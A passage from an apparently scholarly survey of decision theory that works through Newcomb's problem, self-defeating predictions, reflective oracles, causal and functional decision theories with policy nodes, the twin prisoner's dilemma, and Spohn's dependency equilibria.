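An agent can end up in this kind of loop without wanting to defy anyone. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, gives the example of Eve, whose friend Clive wants to borrow $1,000 and promises to return it with $500 on top. Cassandra, who has an excellent record of predicting behaviour, tells Eve that Clive probably won't keep his promise, and that Eve will lend him the money anyway.

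Eve gives Cassandra's opinion a weight of 0.8 and her own earlier opinion a weight of 0.2. With Gaifman's utilities and probabilities, lending then has an expected value of −0.86, compared with 0 for refusing, so Eve should refuse. But if she refuses, Cassandra's second prediction is false. Cassandra's record gets worse, her weight drops to 0.7, and the expected value of lending rises to 0.36, so Eve should lend. If she lends, the prediction comes true, Cassandra's weight goes above 0.8, and Eve should refuse.

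Gaifman argues that Eve can't let an expert's advice guide her choice while also treating that choice as evidence about the expert. Under his more general acyclicity principle, an agent's reasons for choosing an option may refer to the option and its effects, but not to the agent's choosing it. He allows one exception, for what somebody else will learn from the choice, as when a person goes to the airport so that a friend will know they came. The principle implies that agents should not, while deliberating, use estimates of how likely they are to choose an option. Eve therefore disregards Cassandra's second prediction and refuses the loan.

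The principle also requires the agent's choice to be probabilistically independent of every event that the agent judges its choice has no bearing on. If the agent judges this of the contents of Newcomb's closed box, it must ignore the record of rich one-boxers and take both boxes. Gaifman thinks an agent with overwhelming evidence from past games can't sincerely claim that its choice has no bearing on the contents, even though it can't see how the influence would work. He therefore recommends one-boxing. The principle alone doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, because its recommendation depends on which events the agent treats as given.

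Gaifman reverses his verdict when the agent can see inside the box. He regards it as uncontroversial that an agent should take both boxes, whether it knows the box is full or knows it is empty. An agent that does so in the transparent problem would falsify every prediction that it will take only one box.

Acyclicity is a rule about reasons, so it can keep a careful reasoner out of Eve's predicament, but it doesn't apply to Ismael's light box, which has no reasons. The exception for what others learn from a choice also seems to allow for a person who just wants to prove the predictor wrong. Askell makes the related point that if Bob enjoys acting contrary to predictions, he commits no fallacy by taking them into account.

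### Letting the agent and the predictor randomise

Scriven anticipated the objection that a predictor could make a statistical prediction instead. He replied that if the predictor concludes that the subject will choose from a certain half of the options r% of the time, the subject can do so (100 − r)% of the time. This makes the prediction false unless r is 50, in which case 100 − r is also 50 and the subject fulfils the prediction by trying to defy it.

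An accurate forecast exists whenever the agent's response varies continuously with the forecast. Let g(p) be the agent's probability of one-boxing after it learns that the predictor puts that probability at p. Since g(0) is at least 0 and g(1) is at most 1, the difference g(p) − p is zero or more at p = 0 and zero or less at p = 1. The difference is continuous, so it equals zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that p is an accurate forecast. This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For Scriven's subject, g(p) = 1 − p, and the fixed point is one half.

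Bob has no fixed point because his response jumps at 50%. Any forecast of 50% or more makes his true probability 0, and any forecast below 50% makes it 1. A fixed point exists only if Bob may act at random when he hears exactly 50%.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has to fill the box or leave it empty, so it must turn its probability into a definite forecast. Suppose it draws one at random from the agent's own distribution of acts and then gets it wrong 1% of the time. Suppose also that the agent doesn't see the box, but responds to a separate draw from the predictor's distribution of forecasts. Let a be the probability that A = 1 and p the probability that P = 1:

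```
p = 0.99 × a + 0.01 × (1 − a)
a = 1 − p   for the contrary agent
a = p       for the copying agent
```

Both agents have exactly one solution, a = p = 0.5. The act and the forecast are then independent coin tosses that agree half the time, and each agent earns $500,500 on average (0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $1,000). The two policies that ignore the forecast still earn $990,000 and $11,000 against a predictor that is right 99% of the time.

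Randomising gives every policy a solution, but it means giving up the premise that the predictor is reliable whatever agent it faces. Against a contrary agent, the predictor does no better than a coin toss. Scriven argued that a subject that doesn't know the forecast can choose among n options at random and cut the predictor's chance of success to 1/n, which is also one half when there are two options.

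The solution also depends on the agent responding to a separate draw. If the agent sees the actual box, it can do the opposite of what was forecast and make the predictor wrong every time, however the forecast was made. Randomising can therefore help when the agent and predictor model each other, but it doesn't solve the transparent problem.

### Reflective oracles

Two programs can't learn each other's probabilities by running each other, because neither run would ever finish. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates the difficulty with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they choose different sides. In this game, two deterministic programs can't both predict each other correctly and respond with their best move. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form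 (Un)Known Games* (2025) finds the same game in *The Princess Bride*, where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by considering what Westley expects him to think.

Fallenstein and colleagues give all the programs access to one oracle. An oracle, in this sense, is an idealised device that a program can query in the middle of its computation. A query consists of a program M, which returns 0 or 1 and may toss coins and query the oracle itself, and a probability p. The oracle is reflective if it obeys these conditions:

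- if M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle returns 1
- if M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle returns 0
- if the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either, at random

Separate calls are independent, even for the same query. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single reflective oracle exists for all such queries.

Their example is a program that queries the oracle about itself with p = 0.5 and returns the opposite of the result. If the program returned 1 more than half the time, the oracle would always return 1, so the program would always return 0. If it returned 1 less than half the time, the oracle would always return 0, so the program would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the program must return 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may then act as a fair coin. This program is essentially Bob allowed to randomise at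 50%. If a predictor tried to match the program by making a second, independent call to the oracle, it would succeed half the time.

The conditions on a reflective oracle don't determine the outcome for a copying agent, a program that returns the oracle's result unchanged. The program can return 1 always, never or exactly half the time, and each of these is consistent with a reflective oracle. The existence proof guarantees at least one solution, but when there are several, the choice among them has to come from outside the definition.

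Fallenstein and colleagues then use such programs to build agents that make decisions. Each agent has two possible acts and a model of what would happen if it took each one. It calls the oracle once to find out which act has the higher expected utility, then takes that act. In a game between several of these agents, the oracle is reflective on their queries exactly when the probabilities with which they choose their acts form a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Matching pennies has one equilibrium, in which both players choose heads half the time. Conversely, for a finite set of programs that query the oracle only about one another, and only a limited number of times, one can find the oracle's probabilities by solving an ordinary game. For the self-contradicting program, that game has three players.

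No program has to run another to completion or search for a proof about what the other will do, and the agents can treat each other as ordinary parts of the environment. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* similarly uses a shared reflective oracle to let players reason consistently about each other's strategies.

Newcomb's problem fits easily into this framework. Let the predictor fill the box if the oracle returns 1 when queried about the agent with p = 0.5. Fallenstein and colleagues' agent follows causal decision theory, and it evaluates an act by replacing its own output with that act and working out what follows. If the replacement doesn't change the predictor's query, two-boxing is better by $1,000, so the agent two-boxes with certainty, the oracle returns 0 and the box is empty. If the replacement also changes the program in the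 predictor's query, one-boxing is better by $999,000, so the agent one-boxes and gets the million. Both outcomes are consistent and involve no randomness. The oracle resolves the regress, but the modeller still has to decide whether changing the agent's output also changes the program in the query.

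## What does the model recommend if choice and prediction share a cause?

In the closed-box version of Newcomb's problem, the agent never learns the forecast, so the model doesn't need an arrow from P to A. It doesn't need one from A to P either, if something else explains why the act and the forecast agree. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. In Newcomb's problem, that cause would be some fact about the agent that shaped first the forecast and then the act.

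MacDermott and colleagues build such a graph in two steps. They begin with a node for the agent's predisposition to one-box or two-box, with arrows to the act and the forecast. They then drop this node and add one for the agent's policy. Either node can explain the 99% match, but they can lead to different recommendations. Putting both in one model shows why:

```
G := 1 or 0, each with probability 0.5
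F := G
A := F
P := |G − N|   if the predictor reads the predisposition
P := |F − N|   if the predictor reads the policy
U := 1,000,000 × P + 1,000 × (1 − A)
```

G stands for whatever inclined the agent towards one act before it thought about the boxes, such as its upbringing or temperament. Which of the two equations for P applies depends on what the predictor examines. Either way the graph is acyclic, so the equations have exactly one solution before and after any intervention.

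### Which node to intervene on

| Calculation | Predictor reads G | Predictor reads F |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on A, or on F | One-boxing $990,000, two-boxing $11,000 | One-boxing $990,000, two-boxing $11,000 |
| Intervening on A | One-boxing $500,000, two-boxing $501,000 | One-boxing $500,000, two-boxing $501,000 |
| Intervening on F | One-boxing $500,000, two-boxing $501,000 | One-boxing $990,000, two-boxing $11,000 |

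The first two rows are the same as in the small model without G, whichever node the predictor reads.

The intervention do(F = 1) deletes the equation F := G. If the predictor reads F, the forecast changes along with the act, and one-boxing is better by $979,000. If the predictor reads G, only the act changes, and two-boxing is again better by $1,000. Intervening on the policy therefore favours one-boxing only if the policy is a cause of the forecast.

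Records of ordinary play can't distinguish the two kinds of predictor in this model, because F always equals G. They could if some agents acted against their predispositions. If one agent in ten did, a predictor that reads only G would be right 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 89.2% of the time. It can stay right 99% of the time only if agents' policies almost never depart from their predispositions.

The first row of the table also assumes that the agent doesn't know its own policy. In a 1982 book, Ellery Eells drew a graph in which an unidentified common cause influences the forecast directly but influences the act only through the agent's intention. According to Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), Eells argued that an agent aware of its own intention gets no further evidence about the box from its act. Suppose there is a tiny chance that the agent's hand slips, so that A differs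 from F. An agent that knows F = 1 expects a full box with 99% probability even if its hand slips, so it expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $991,000 from two-boxing. An agent that knows F = 0 expects $10,000 and $11,000. Two-boxing is $1,000 better in both cases, even though the agent only conditions and never intervenes.

These figures are the same if the predictor reads F. Eells's argument therefore depends on the agent treating its policy as a known fact, so it doesn't apply to an agent that is still choosing one.

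### Mechanised graphs

MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised causal graphs to make such choices explicit. Each object-level variable, here A, P and U, gets one extra parent, its mechanism, which sets the variable's probability distribution given its object-level parents. The mechanism of the act is the agent's decision rule, F, and an arrow runs from F to the mechanism of the prediction. In the closed-box problem, F = 1 sets the prediction's mechanism to "forecast one-boxing with probability 0.99", and F = 0 changes that probability to 0.01. The graph no longer needs a separate predisposition node to explain the correlation between act and prediction.

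They then sort decision theories by two criteria. The first is whether a theory conditions on the act, intervenes in a physical causal model, or intervenes in a "logical" one, where changing an algorithm's output changes it wherever the algorithm runs. The second is whether the theory is updateful, meaning that it evaluates acts given what the agent has seen, or updateless.

| Theory | What it maximises | Closed box | Transparent boxes |
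|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | E[U \| A = a, observations] | One-box | Two-box |
| Causal | E[U \| do(A = a), observations] | Two-box | Two-box |
| Updateful functional | E[U \| do(A = a), observations], logical model | One-box | Two-box |
| Updateless evidential | E[U \| F = f] | One-box | One-box |
| Updateless causal | E[U \| do(F = f)] | One-box | One-box |
| Functional | E[U \| do(F = f)], logical model | One-box | One-box |

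(One sentence in their paper has the causal agent one-boxing in the transparent problem. It must be a slip, because their table and the surrounding argument give two-boxing.)

In the closed-box problem, the evidential agent one-boxes because its act is evidence about its decision rule, which is evidence about the predictor's mechanism, and so about the forecast and the payoff. The causal agent intervenes on its act, so the act is no longer evidence about its decision rule, and it two-boxes. The updateful functional theory also intervenes on the act but still one-boxes, because MacDermott and colleagues reverse the arrow between F and A, on the idea that choosing an act logically affects what one's decision rule must be.

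In the transparent problem, only the updateless theories one-box on seeing a full box. To do the same, an updateful agent would have to choose a policy instead of an act and also stop conditioning on having seen the full box. If it chooses a policy but still conditions on seeing the full box, the payoff for any policy is $1,000,000 + $1,000 × (1 − F(1)), which is highest when F(1) = 0, so it two-boxes. MacDermott and colleagues remark that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a policy differs from choosing an act if the agent conditions on its observations either way. They therefore think of all six theories as rating policies, and distinguish the theories partly by whether they take the current observation into account.

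Ignoring an observation is hard to defend in some cases. Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, describes a psychologist who tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks the agent for $5. On heads, he pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $5 = $499,997.50, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses the agent $5.

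Barnett recommends paying but admits having no compelling argument for it in this case. The support comes from Derek Parfit's example of a traveller, stranded in a desert and unable to lie convincingly, who promises a driver a reward on reaching home. A traveller who will condition on being safely home will have no reason to pay once there, so the driver can tell the promise is false and leaves. A traveller who ignores the observation of being home will pay, so the driver rescues them.

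The updateless causal and evidential theories agree on both versions of Newcomb's problem, but they can differ when the predictor reads G. Conditioning on F then favours one-boxing by $979,000, while intervening on F favours two-boxing by $1,000. The same disagreement occurs in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Barnett prefers the causal way of choosing policies because a policy of smoking doesn't give the agent the lesion, so abstaining would be evidence of a lower cancer risk without lowering it. MacDermott and colleagues consider updateless evidential theory probably good enough in practice, because it needs only statistical records and seems to disagree with functional theory only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as this one.

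The policy node also changes the randomised experiment. For updateless causal theory, MacDermott and colleagues would randomly assign decision rules instead of acts. In the 1,000-player example, 500 players would be assigned each policy before the predictor examines anyone. If the predictor reads policies, about 495 of the assigned one-boxers and 5 of the assigned two-boxers find the million. If it reads only predispositions, the expected number is 250 in each group.

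### Spohn's case that causal decision theorists should one-box

Spohn had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but he came to think it self-pitying for two-boxers to defend themselves by saying that the problem rewards irrationality. He wanted to one-box without giving up causal decision theory, so he changed the model.

Spohn's reflexive model adds decision nodes to the acts and events of an ordinary decision model. A decision node stands for the agent's whole state of beliefs and desires as it settles on an intention, and each act has one decision node as its only parent. A decision can have effects besides the act, because other people often read our intentions from our faces and habits before we act. In Newcomb's problem, Spohn lets the agent's decision influence the forecast, so his decision node takes the place of F in the model above with a predictor that reads F. With the standing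 payoffs, one-boxing is better by $979,000, and every arrow in the graph is an ordinary causal one that points forwards in time.

Spohn finds the argument easier to accept for Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, they intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness. A brain scanner checks for the intention at midnight, and the payment doesn't depend on what the person does at noon. If the person decides only at noon, after the scan, drinking has no benefit. If they really decide before midnight, the decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness. Spohn thinks being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so the person drinks at noon.

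The same point holds in a variant of the smoking lesion where the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. Somebody who knows this should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. Spohn still advises a person with the ordinary smoking gene to smoke, because there the common cause lies outside the person's decision.

Most decision models have no decision nodes, so Spohn has to show that an ordinary model gives the same advice once he removes the decision node. Removing a common cause from a model leaves its two effects correlated, and his general rule represents the correlation with an arrow from the earlier effect to the later one. In Newcomb's problem, the arrow would run from the prediction P to the act A. A deliberating agent treats its act as having no causes within the model, so it would delete every arrow into A, including this one. That would leave the two-boxer's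 graph, in which two-boxing is better by $1,000.

Spohn therefore adopts a special rule for the effects of the agent's own decision, under which the new arrow always starts at the act, even if it points backwards in time. The arrow survives the deletion, and the ordinary model then contains P := |A − N|, the same equation that two-boxers rejected in the loop model. Spohn calls this a shadow arrow and interprets it as the trace of a common cause that the smaller model leaves out. An earlier paper of his on games similarly interpreted an apparent mutual dependence between two players' acts. He argues that a decision's effects should be treated the same whether they come before or after the act, since their timing doesn't change the causal structure.

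With the node removed, the $979,000 margin depends entirely on that rule about the arrow's direction. The rule is reasonable only when the act comes from the decision, so it fails for the lottery that assigned players their acts at noon.

Eells's argument also applies to Spohn's account, because Spohn requires the agent to know its present decision situation with certainty. Given that knowledge, the act and the prediction are independent, and two-boxing would pay $1,000 more. Spohn avoids this result by removing the agent's knowledge of its decision situation, and everything that follows from that knowledge, before he calculates expected payoffs. He defends this step by arguing that an agent's belief about what it will decide plays no part in forming the decision.

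### Is this still causal decision theory?

Timing is a problem for Spohn's account. In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks for an early decision, but in Newcomb's problem the agent may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. He answers that agents can be committed to something without having thought about it. Most people have never asked themselves whether there are polar bears in Africa, yet their minds have long been made up. A rational agent could likewise have been committed to one-boxing all along and discover this when it deliberates, and the predictor could have noticed its consistent rationality beforehand.

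Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, also treat a decision as extended in time. They compare it to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball has left the club. On their account, a decision has to cohere with the player's other psychological states, and this links her choice and the forecast through a common cause. They conclude that the standard argument for two-boxing is mistaken. In a footnote, they list earlier defenders of one-boxing and single out only Spohn's reasoning as directly relevant to their own.

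Another objection is that Spohn has changed the theory and kept its name. MacDermott and colleagues list intervening on the decision rule as a separate theory, updateless causal decision theory. Barnett, who independently reached a similar view, believes it is equivalent to Spohn's and calls it policy-based causal decision theory. In Barnett's account, the ordinary causal theorist and the policy-based theorist use the same graph of Newcomb's problem and differ only in the node they intervene on.

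Spohn replies that two-boxing can't define causal decision theory, because Eells two-boxes and philosophers class his theory as evidential. Spohn also rejects purely evidential reasons in general, and accepts a correlation as a reason only when the agent's own decision produces it.

This answers the charge that he has become an evidential theorist, but the two-boxer has a more basic objection. When the agent chooses, its state at the time of the forecast is as much a part of the past as the placing of the money. If the agent was already committed, deliberation can only reveal the commitment, and if it wasn't, intervening on F evaluates a policy that it no longer has time to adopt. Causal decision theory is usually a rule for choosing among the options available now, which are only the two acts. Barnett holds instead that agents have control over what kind of agent they are, and rates the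 options accordingly. Intervening on F depends on accepting some claim of this sort, whether the theory is called causal or evidential.

Another option is to connect A and P without a common cause. Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, replies to Spohn with "causal knowledge patterns", which are causal models that also encode the decision-maker's non-causal knowledge as "epistemic contours". He also arrives at one-boxing, and claims that his route is more intuitive and closer to Nozick's story. He asks how causality must be understood if these hybrid models are to support causal inference.

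That is also the difficulty for his proposal. If the agent rates its acts by intervening on them, the non-causal link between act and forecast has to survive the intervention. Otherwise two-boxing wins by $1,000 as before. The agent knows that forecasts match acts from cases in which people chose for themselves, and the match could fail if somebody else set the act. Spohn's common cause explains when the link should hold, namely for acts that result from the decision. A non-causal link needs some other rule to determine when it holds.

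### What counts as part of the policy

The results for G and F differ in the table above, so a modeller has to decide where the agent's policy begins. Barnett proposes that the policy node stands for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an artificial agent, this would be its original source code, even if only sketched on a napkin, as long as it causally led to the system now running. For a human, it would be some collection of neurons.

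The definition has to exclude earlier causes. In a deterministic universe, the initial state already determines the agent's policy. Without the requirement of implementation, the node might stand for that state, and the agent would then be choosing among initial states of the universe. Barnett's definition also excludes the programmer who wrote the source code, who influenced the policy but isn't a copy of it.

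The theory doesn't clearly separate a human being's policy from the influences on it. If the lesion that inclines a person to smoke counts as part of the policy, choosing a policy would include choosing whether to have the lesion, and the theory would recommend not smoking. Barnett thinks the lesion is intuitively only an influence on the policy, but admits that where to draw the line in general "appears worryingly arbitrary". The same question arises for a predictor that works from a player's upbringing. Treating upbringing as part of the policy makes one-boxing better by $979,000, and treating it as an outside influence makes two-boxing better by $1,000.

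### Setting the decision theory of a whole population

Sjölander avoids the question of what an agent controls by rating decision theories from the outside. His model has a node D for the decision theory that the agent follows and a node M for the agent's own model of the situation. G contains the other facts that the predictor uses, such as age, sex and education. With act and prediction coded as before, and f standing for an unspecified function in each line, the equations are:

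```
G := f(chance)
D := f(G, chance)
M := f(G, D, chance)
P := f(G, D, chance)
A := f(D, M, G, chance)
U := 1,000,000 × P + 1,000 × (1 − A)
```

He measures the performance of a decision theory d by the expected payoff if an intervention made everybody follow it, E[U | do(D = d)]. He describes this as the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could promote a decision theory through education or regulation. The quantities that evidential and causal decision theory maximise can't serve as this measure, because they rate acts rather than theories and because using them would judge each theory by its own standard.

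Sjölander assumes that the agents' models are correct, at least in the part their own theory needs. Causal agents then two-box. Evidential agents one-box if the probability that the box is full is higher for one-boxers than for two-boxers by more than the ratio of the two sums, $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001. With the standing predictor, the difference is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so they one-box.

Let Δ be the probability that the box is full if everyone follows evidential theory, minus the probability that it is full if everyone follows causal theory. Evidential agents get $1,000,000 × Δ more from this box on average, but they give up the $1,000 that causal agents always collect. They do better on average when Δ is greater than 0.001 and worse when it is smaller.

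The two conditions have the same threshold, but the first is about a correlation in the existing population, while Δ is about the effect of changing people's decision theory. Suppose the predictor looks only at G, which also determines each person's decision theory. Half the population is evidential and finds the box full 99% of the time, and the other half is causal and finds it full 1% of the time. The correlation is 0.98, so evidential agents one-box, and their beliefs are correct. But Δ is 0, because changing someone's decision theory would not change the forecast. Making everybody evidential would give people an average of $500,000, compared with $501,000 for making everybody causal.

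This reverses if the agent's decision theory has even a slight influence on the forecast. Suppose the predictor looks at the agent's decision theory in a fraction r of cases and at G in the rest, and is right 99% of the time about whatever it looks at. Then Δ = 0.98 × r, and evidential theory performs better once r exceeds about 1 in 980. If the predictor always looks at the decision theory, evidential theory averages $990,000 and causal theory averages $11,000, the same as for an intervention on F when the predictor reads F.

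For this comparison, Sjölander also assumes that if two decision theories lead to the same act, the predictor is equally likely to forecast that act for both. Otherwise, one group of two-boxers might find more full boxes than another just by being harder to predict. Given the assumption, every theory that always leads to one-boxing gets the same score, so the result gives no reason to prefer evidential theory to functional theory in Newcomb's problem.

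It also requires the evidential agents to use statistics from before the intervention. After the intervention they all one-box, so their population has no two-boxers from whom to estimate the payoff of two-boxing. Sjölander acknowledges some circularity in assuming that the evidential model is correct, but replies that the agent's model exists before the act and helps to cause it.

The paper also introduces personal decision theory, in which each agent chooses the act that maximises its own payoff according to its model, instead of the population's average payoff. Sjölander proves that if the agents' models are correct and a decision theory affects the payoff only through the act, personal theory performs best and causal theory performs at least as well as evidential theory. Newcomb's problem breaks the second condition whenever D influences P, because the decision theory then also affects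 the payoff through the contents of the box. A personal agent two-boxes in Newcomb's problem and does as well as a causal agent.

A theory that recommends randomising could do better than any of these. Let t be the probability of two-boxing and q(t) the probability that the predictor forecasts it. The average payoff is $1,000 × t + $1,000,000 × (1 − q(t)). Never two-boxing is best if the slope of q is always above 0.001, and always two-boxing is best if the slope is always below 0.001. Otherwise, Sjölander locates the best mixture where the slope equals 0.001, though this point is a maximum only if the slope is rising there.

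For a predictor with q(t) = t², the agent does best at t = 0.0005, where it averages 25 cents more than it would by always one-boxing. The agent can gain more if the predictor forecasts the likelier act 99% of the time. By two-boxing with probability 0.49, it then averages $990,490, which is $490 more than it would get by always one-boxing. But this predictor's forecasts match the agent's acts only 51% of the time.

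## Does a shared cause still work when each side models the other?

In the common-cause model, the predictor examines the agent, but the agent doesn't examine the predictor. It is easiest to let each side reason about the other when both reason in exactly the same way. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two players running the same program sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

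The payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, as in Lewis's case of the two prisoners. Let A be 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects, and let B be 1 if the twin cooperates and 0 if it defects. The agent's payoff is then U = 1,000,000 × B + 1,000 × (1 − A).

### Two graphs for one program

MacDermott and colleagues suppose that the agent can see that its opponent has identical source code. The code will compile into the same policy for both, but the agent can find out what that policy does only by deciding. If the agent starts out undecided between the two acts, the equations are:

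```
Code := 1 or 0, each with probability 0.5
F₁ := Code
F₂ := Code
A := F₁
B := F₂
```

F₁ is the agent's policy and F₂ is the twin's. In the physical graph, the code is a common cause of two separate policies, and intervening on F₁ changes the result of compiling the code on the agent's machine but not on the twin's. In the logical graph, intervening on F₁ changes how the code compiles everywhere, so the graph also has an arrow from F₁ to F₂. Soares and Fallenstein draw the logical version with a single node for the algorithm and an arrow from it to each player's act.

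| Calculation | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on A | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Intervening on F₁, physical graph | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Intervening on F₁, logical graph | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory therefore recommends defecting, while evidential and functional decision theory recommend cooperating. Choosing a policy instead of an act doesn't change the causal recommendation. The updateless causal theory one-boxes in both versions of Newcomb's problem, but it recommends defecting against a twin because the twin's policy depends on the code and not on the agent's policy.

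In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that runs a copy of the agent's code is in the same position as the twin. In the physical graph, intervening on the policy compiled on the agent's machine would favour two-boxing by $1,000. Barnett's definition avoids this result because it traces the policy back to the original source code, and intervening on that code changes what both the agent and the copy do.

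Soares and Fallenstein describe two times when someone might change the program. Before it is copied, causal decision theory recommends making it cooperate, because both players will then cooperate. After it is copied, the theory recommends making one copy defect, because the other won't change. Both recommendations are sound for an outside programmer. The disagreement is about whether an agent making a decision is more like a programmer changing the program before the copying or one changing a single copy afterwards.

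This disagreement also arises when the twin is imperfect. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. On the logical reading, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The two acts are worth the same when the opponent matches the agent 75% of the time.

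### What the logical node stands for

Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems that compute the same function "subjunctively depend" on that function. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, what she writes depends on the calculator's output both causally and subjunctively. Coincidences are excluded. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are not subjunctively dependent, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the Paris one were green.

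Two programs may also be correlated without a common cause in Reichenbach's sense. Humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe might each discover arithmetic and build working calculators. The answers would match, although neither calculator's history influenced the other. A shared program's source code is a physical event that can serve as the common cause, but independently invented programs may be connected only by the function they compute. Levinstein and Soares argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that the correlation with a twin's act is not spurious, so an agent should take it into account when it imagines acting differently.

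The drawback is that a function's output is logically necessary. If the function returns "cooperate" for a certain input, then no possible world has it returning "defect" for that input, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in every possible world. To compare its options, the agent must still reason about the impossible output. Yudkowsky and Soares consider avoiding this by having the agent imagine that it used a different function. In Newcomb's problem, though, the predictor forecasts the output of the function the agent actually uses. The agent would have to imagine every predictor of that function behaving as if the function were the other one, which raises the same difficulty.

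MacDermott and colleagues point out that a causal model has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. An experimenter can assign acts or physical policies at random, but nobody yet knows what experiment or observation would reveal the effects of a logical intervention. With twins, an experimenter can get the same figures physically by editing the code before it compiles, but this isn't possible for two calculators with no shared origin.

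Even drawing the graph is hard. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm in an opponent whose code is obfuscated or written in another programming language. They also ask what happens to other agents that base their decisions on an imperfect model of the agent. An opponent with an imperfect model doesn't run the agent's algorithm, so the two can't share a node, but the opponent's output still depends on what that algorithm does.

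In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they posit a shared logical object only to simplify the exposition. They could instead have said that the decision-makers depend on each other. The choice of description makes little difference for twins, but describing two different programs as depending on each other brings back the loop.

### Two programs that consult each other

Suppose the agent runs a program F that calls the predictor's program, Q, and bases its act on the result. Q in turn calls F and forecasts whatever F returns. Neither program is a copy of the other, so each needs its own node. Let x be the output of F and y the output of Q:

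```
x := F(y)
y := Q(x)
A := x
P := |y − N|
```

An arrow runs from x to y and another from y to x, so the loop between the act and the forecast has become a loop between two algorithms.

This answers the objection about time. Function outputs have no dates, so the arrow from x to y doesn't require today's act to influence yesterday's forecast. Intervening on A favours two-boxing and intervening on x favours one-boxing, as in the common-cause model with a predictor that reads the policy.

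The mathematical difficulty remains. If Q returns x, the copying agent again has two solutions and the contrary agent has none, as in the loop model with a perfect predictor. This holds whether or not the predictor errs, because the error N is now outside the loop. If each program actually runs the other, neither finishes unless something stops the chain of calls.

One way to avoid the loop is to treat the two programs as a single node. This is physically justified because each side works with a copy of the other's program, so the texts of F and Q each influence both the act and the forecast. Replacing F with another program changes A and P together. But the graph doesn't show which act and forecast result from a given pair of programs. Someone has to work that out for every pair, which for the copying and contrary agents is the original problem again. The agent also can't simply choose the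 pair's joint output, because it would choose two-boxing with a forecast of one-boxing, which pays $1,001,000 but can't happen with an accurate predictor.

Another approach, used by MacDermott and colleagues, is to model the world from one agent's point of view, with the agent treating its own policy as the cause and the other side's as the effect. This seems reasonable when the other side is a predictor that aims only for accuracy, but it fails when both sides do it. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game due to Vladimir Slepnev in which two players each write down an integer from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A human plays against an agent that can fully simulate the human. The human expects the agent to foresee a 9 and respond with 1, so the human writes 9 and gets $9. If both players reasoned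 this way, both would write 9 and get nothing. Each player's model would be free of loops, but each would wrongly treat the other as the one who responds.

The remaining option is to solve for both sides at once, as game theorists do. They usually assume that the players choose independently, which discards the dependence that makes these cases difficult. Wolfgang Spohn made the fullest attempt to keep that dependence.

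### Spohn's dependency equilibria

Spohn thought of the idea in 1982 but dismissed it as nonsense because it seemed to require two acts to cause each other. He published it at length two decades later in Spohn (2003), *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, and more briefly in Spohn (2007), *Dependency Equilibria*. He wanted to show that cooperation can be rational in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

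He starts with a joint probability distribution over the two players' acts, which may contain any correlation. For each of her acts, a player works out her expected payoff given that act, using the probabilities of the other player's acts conditional on it. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if, for both players, every act with positive probability has a conditional payoff at least as high as that of every other act. For the first player, with acts a and a′ and the other player's acts b, the condition is:

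Σ p(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) × u(a′, b), for every a with p(a) > 0 and every a′.

The sums run over the other player's acts. If a player gives positive probability to two acts, their conditional payoffs must be equal.

In a Nash equilibrium, the players' acts are independent, so p(b | a) is the same for every a. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium allows the acts to be correlated. A mediator draws a pair of acts at random and tells each player only her own part. The distribution the mediator draws from is an equilibrium if no player would gain by switching to another act while the probabilities of the other player's acts stay the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player told to cooperate would always gain by defecting, so joint defection is the only correlated equilibrium. In Spohn's version, the probabilities of the other player's acts change with the player's own act.

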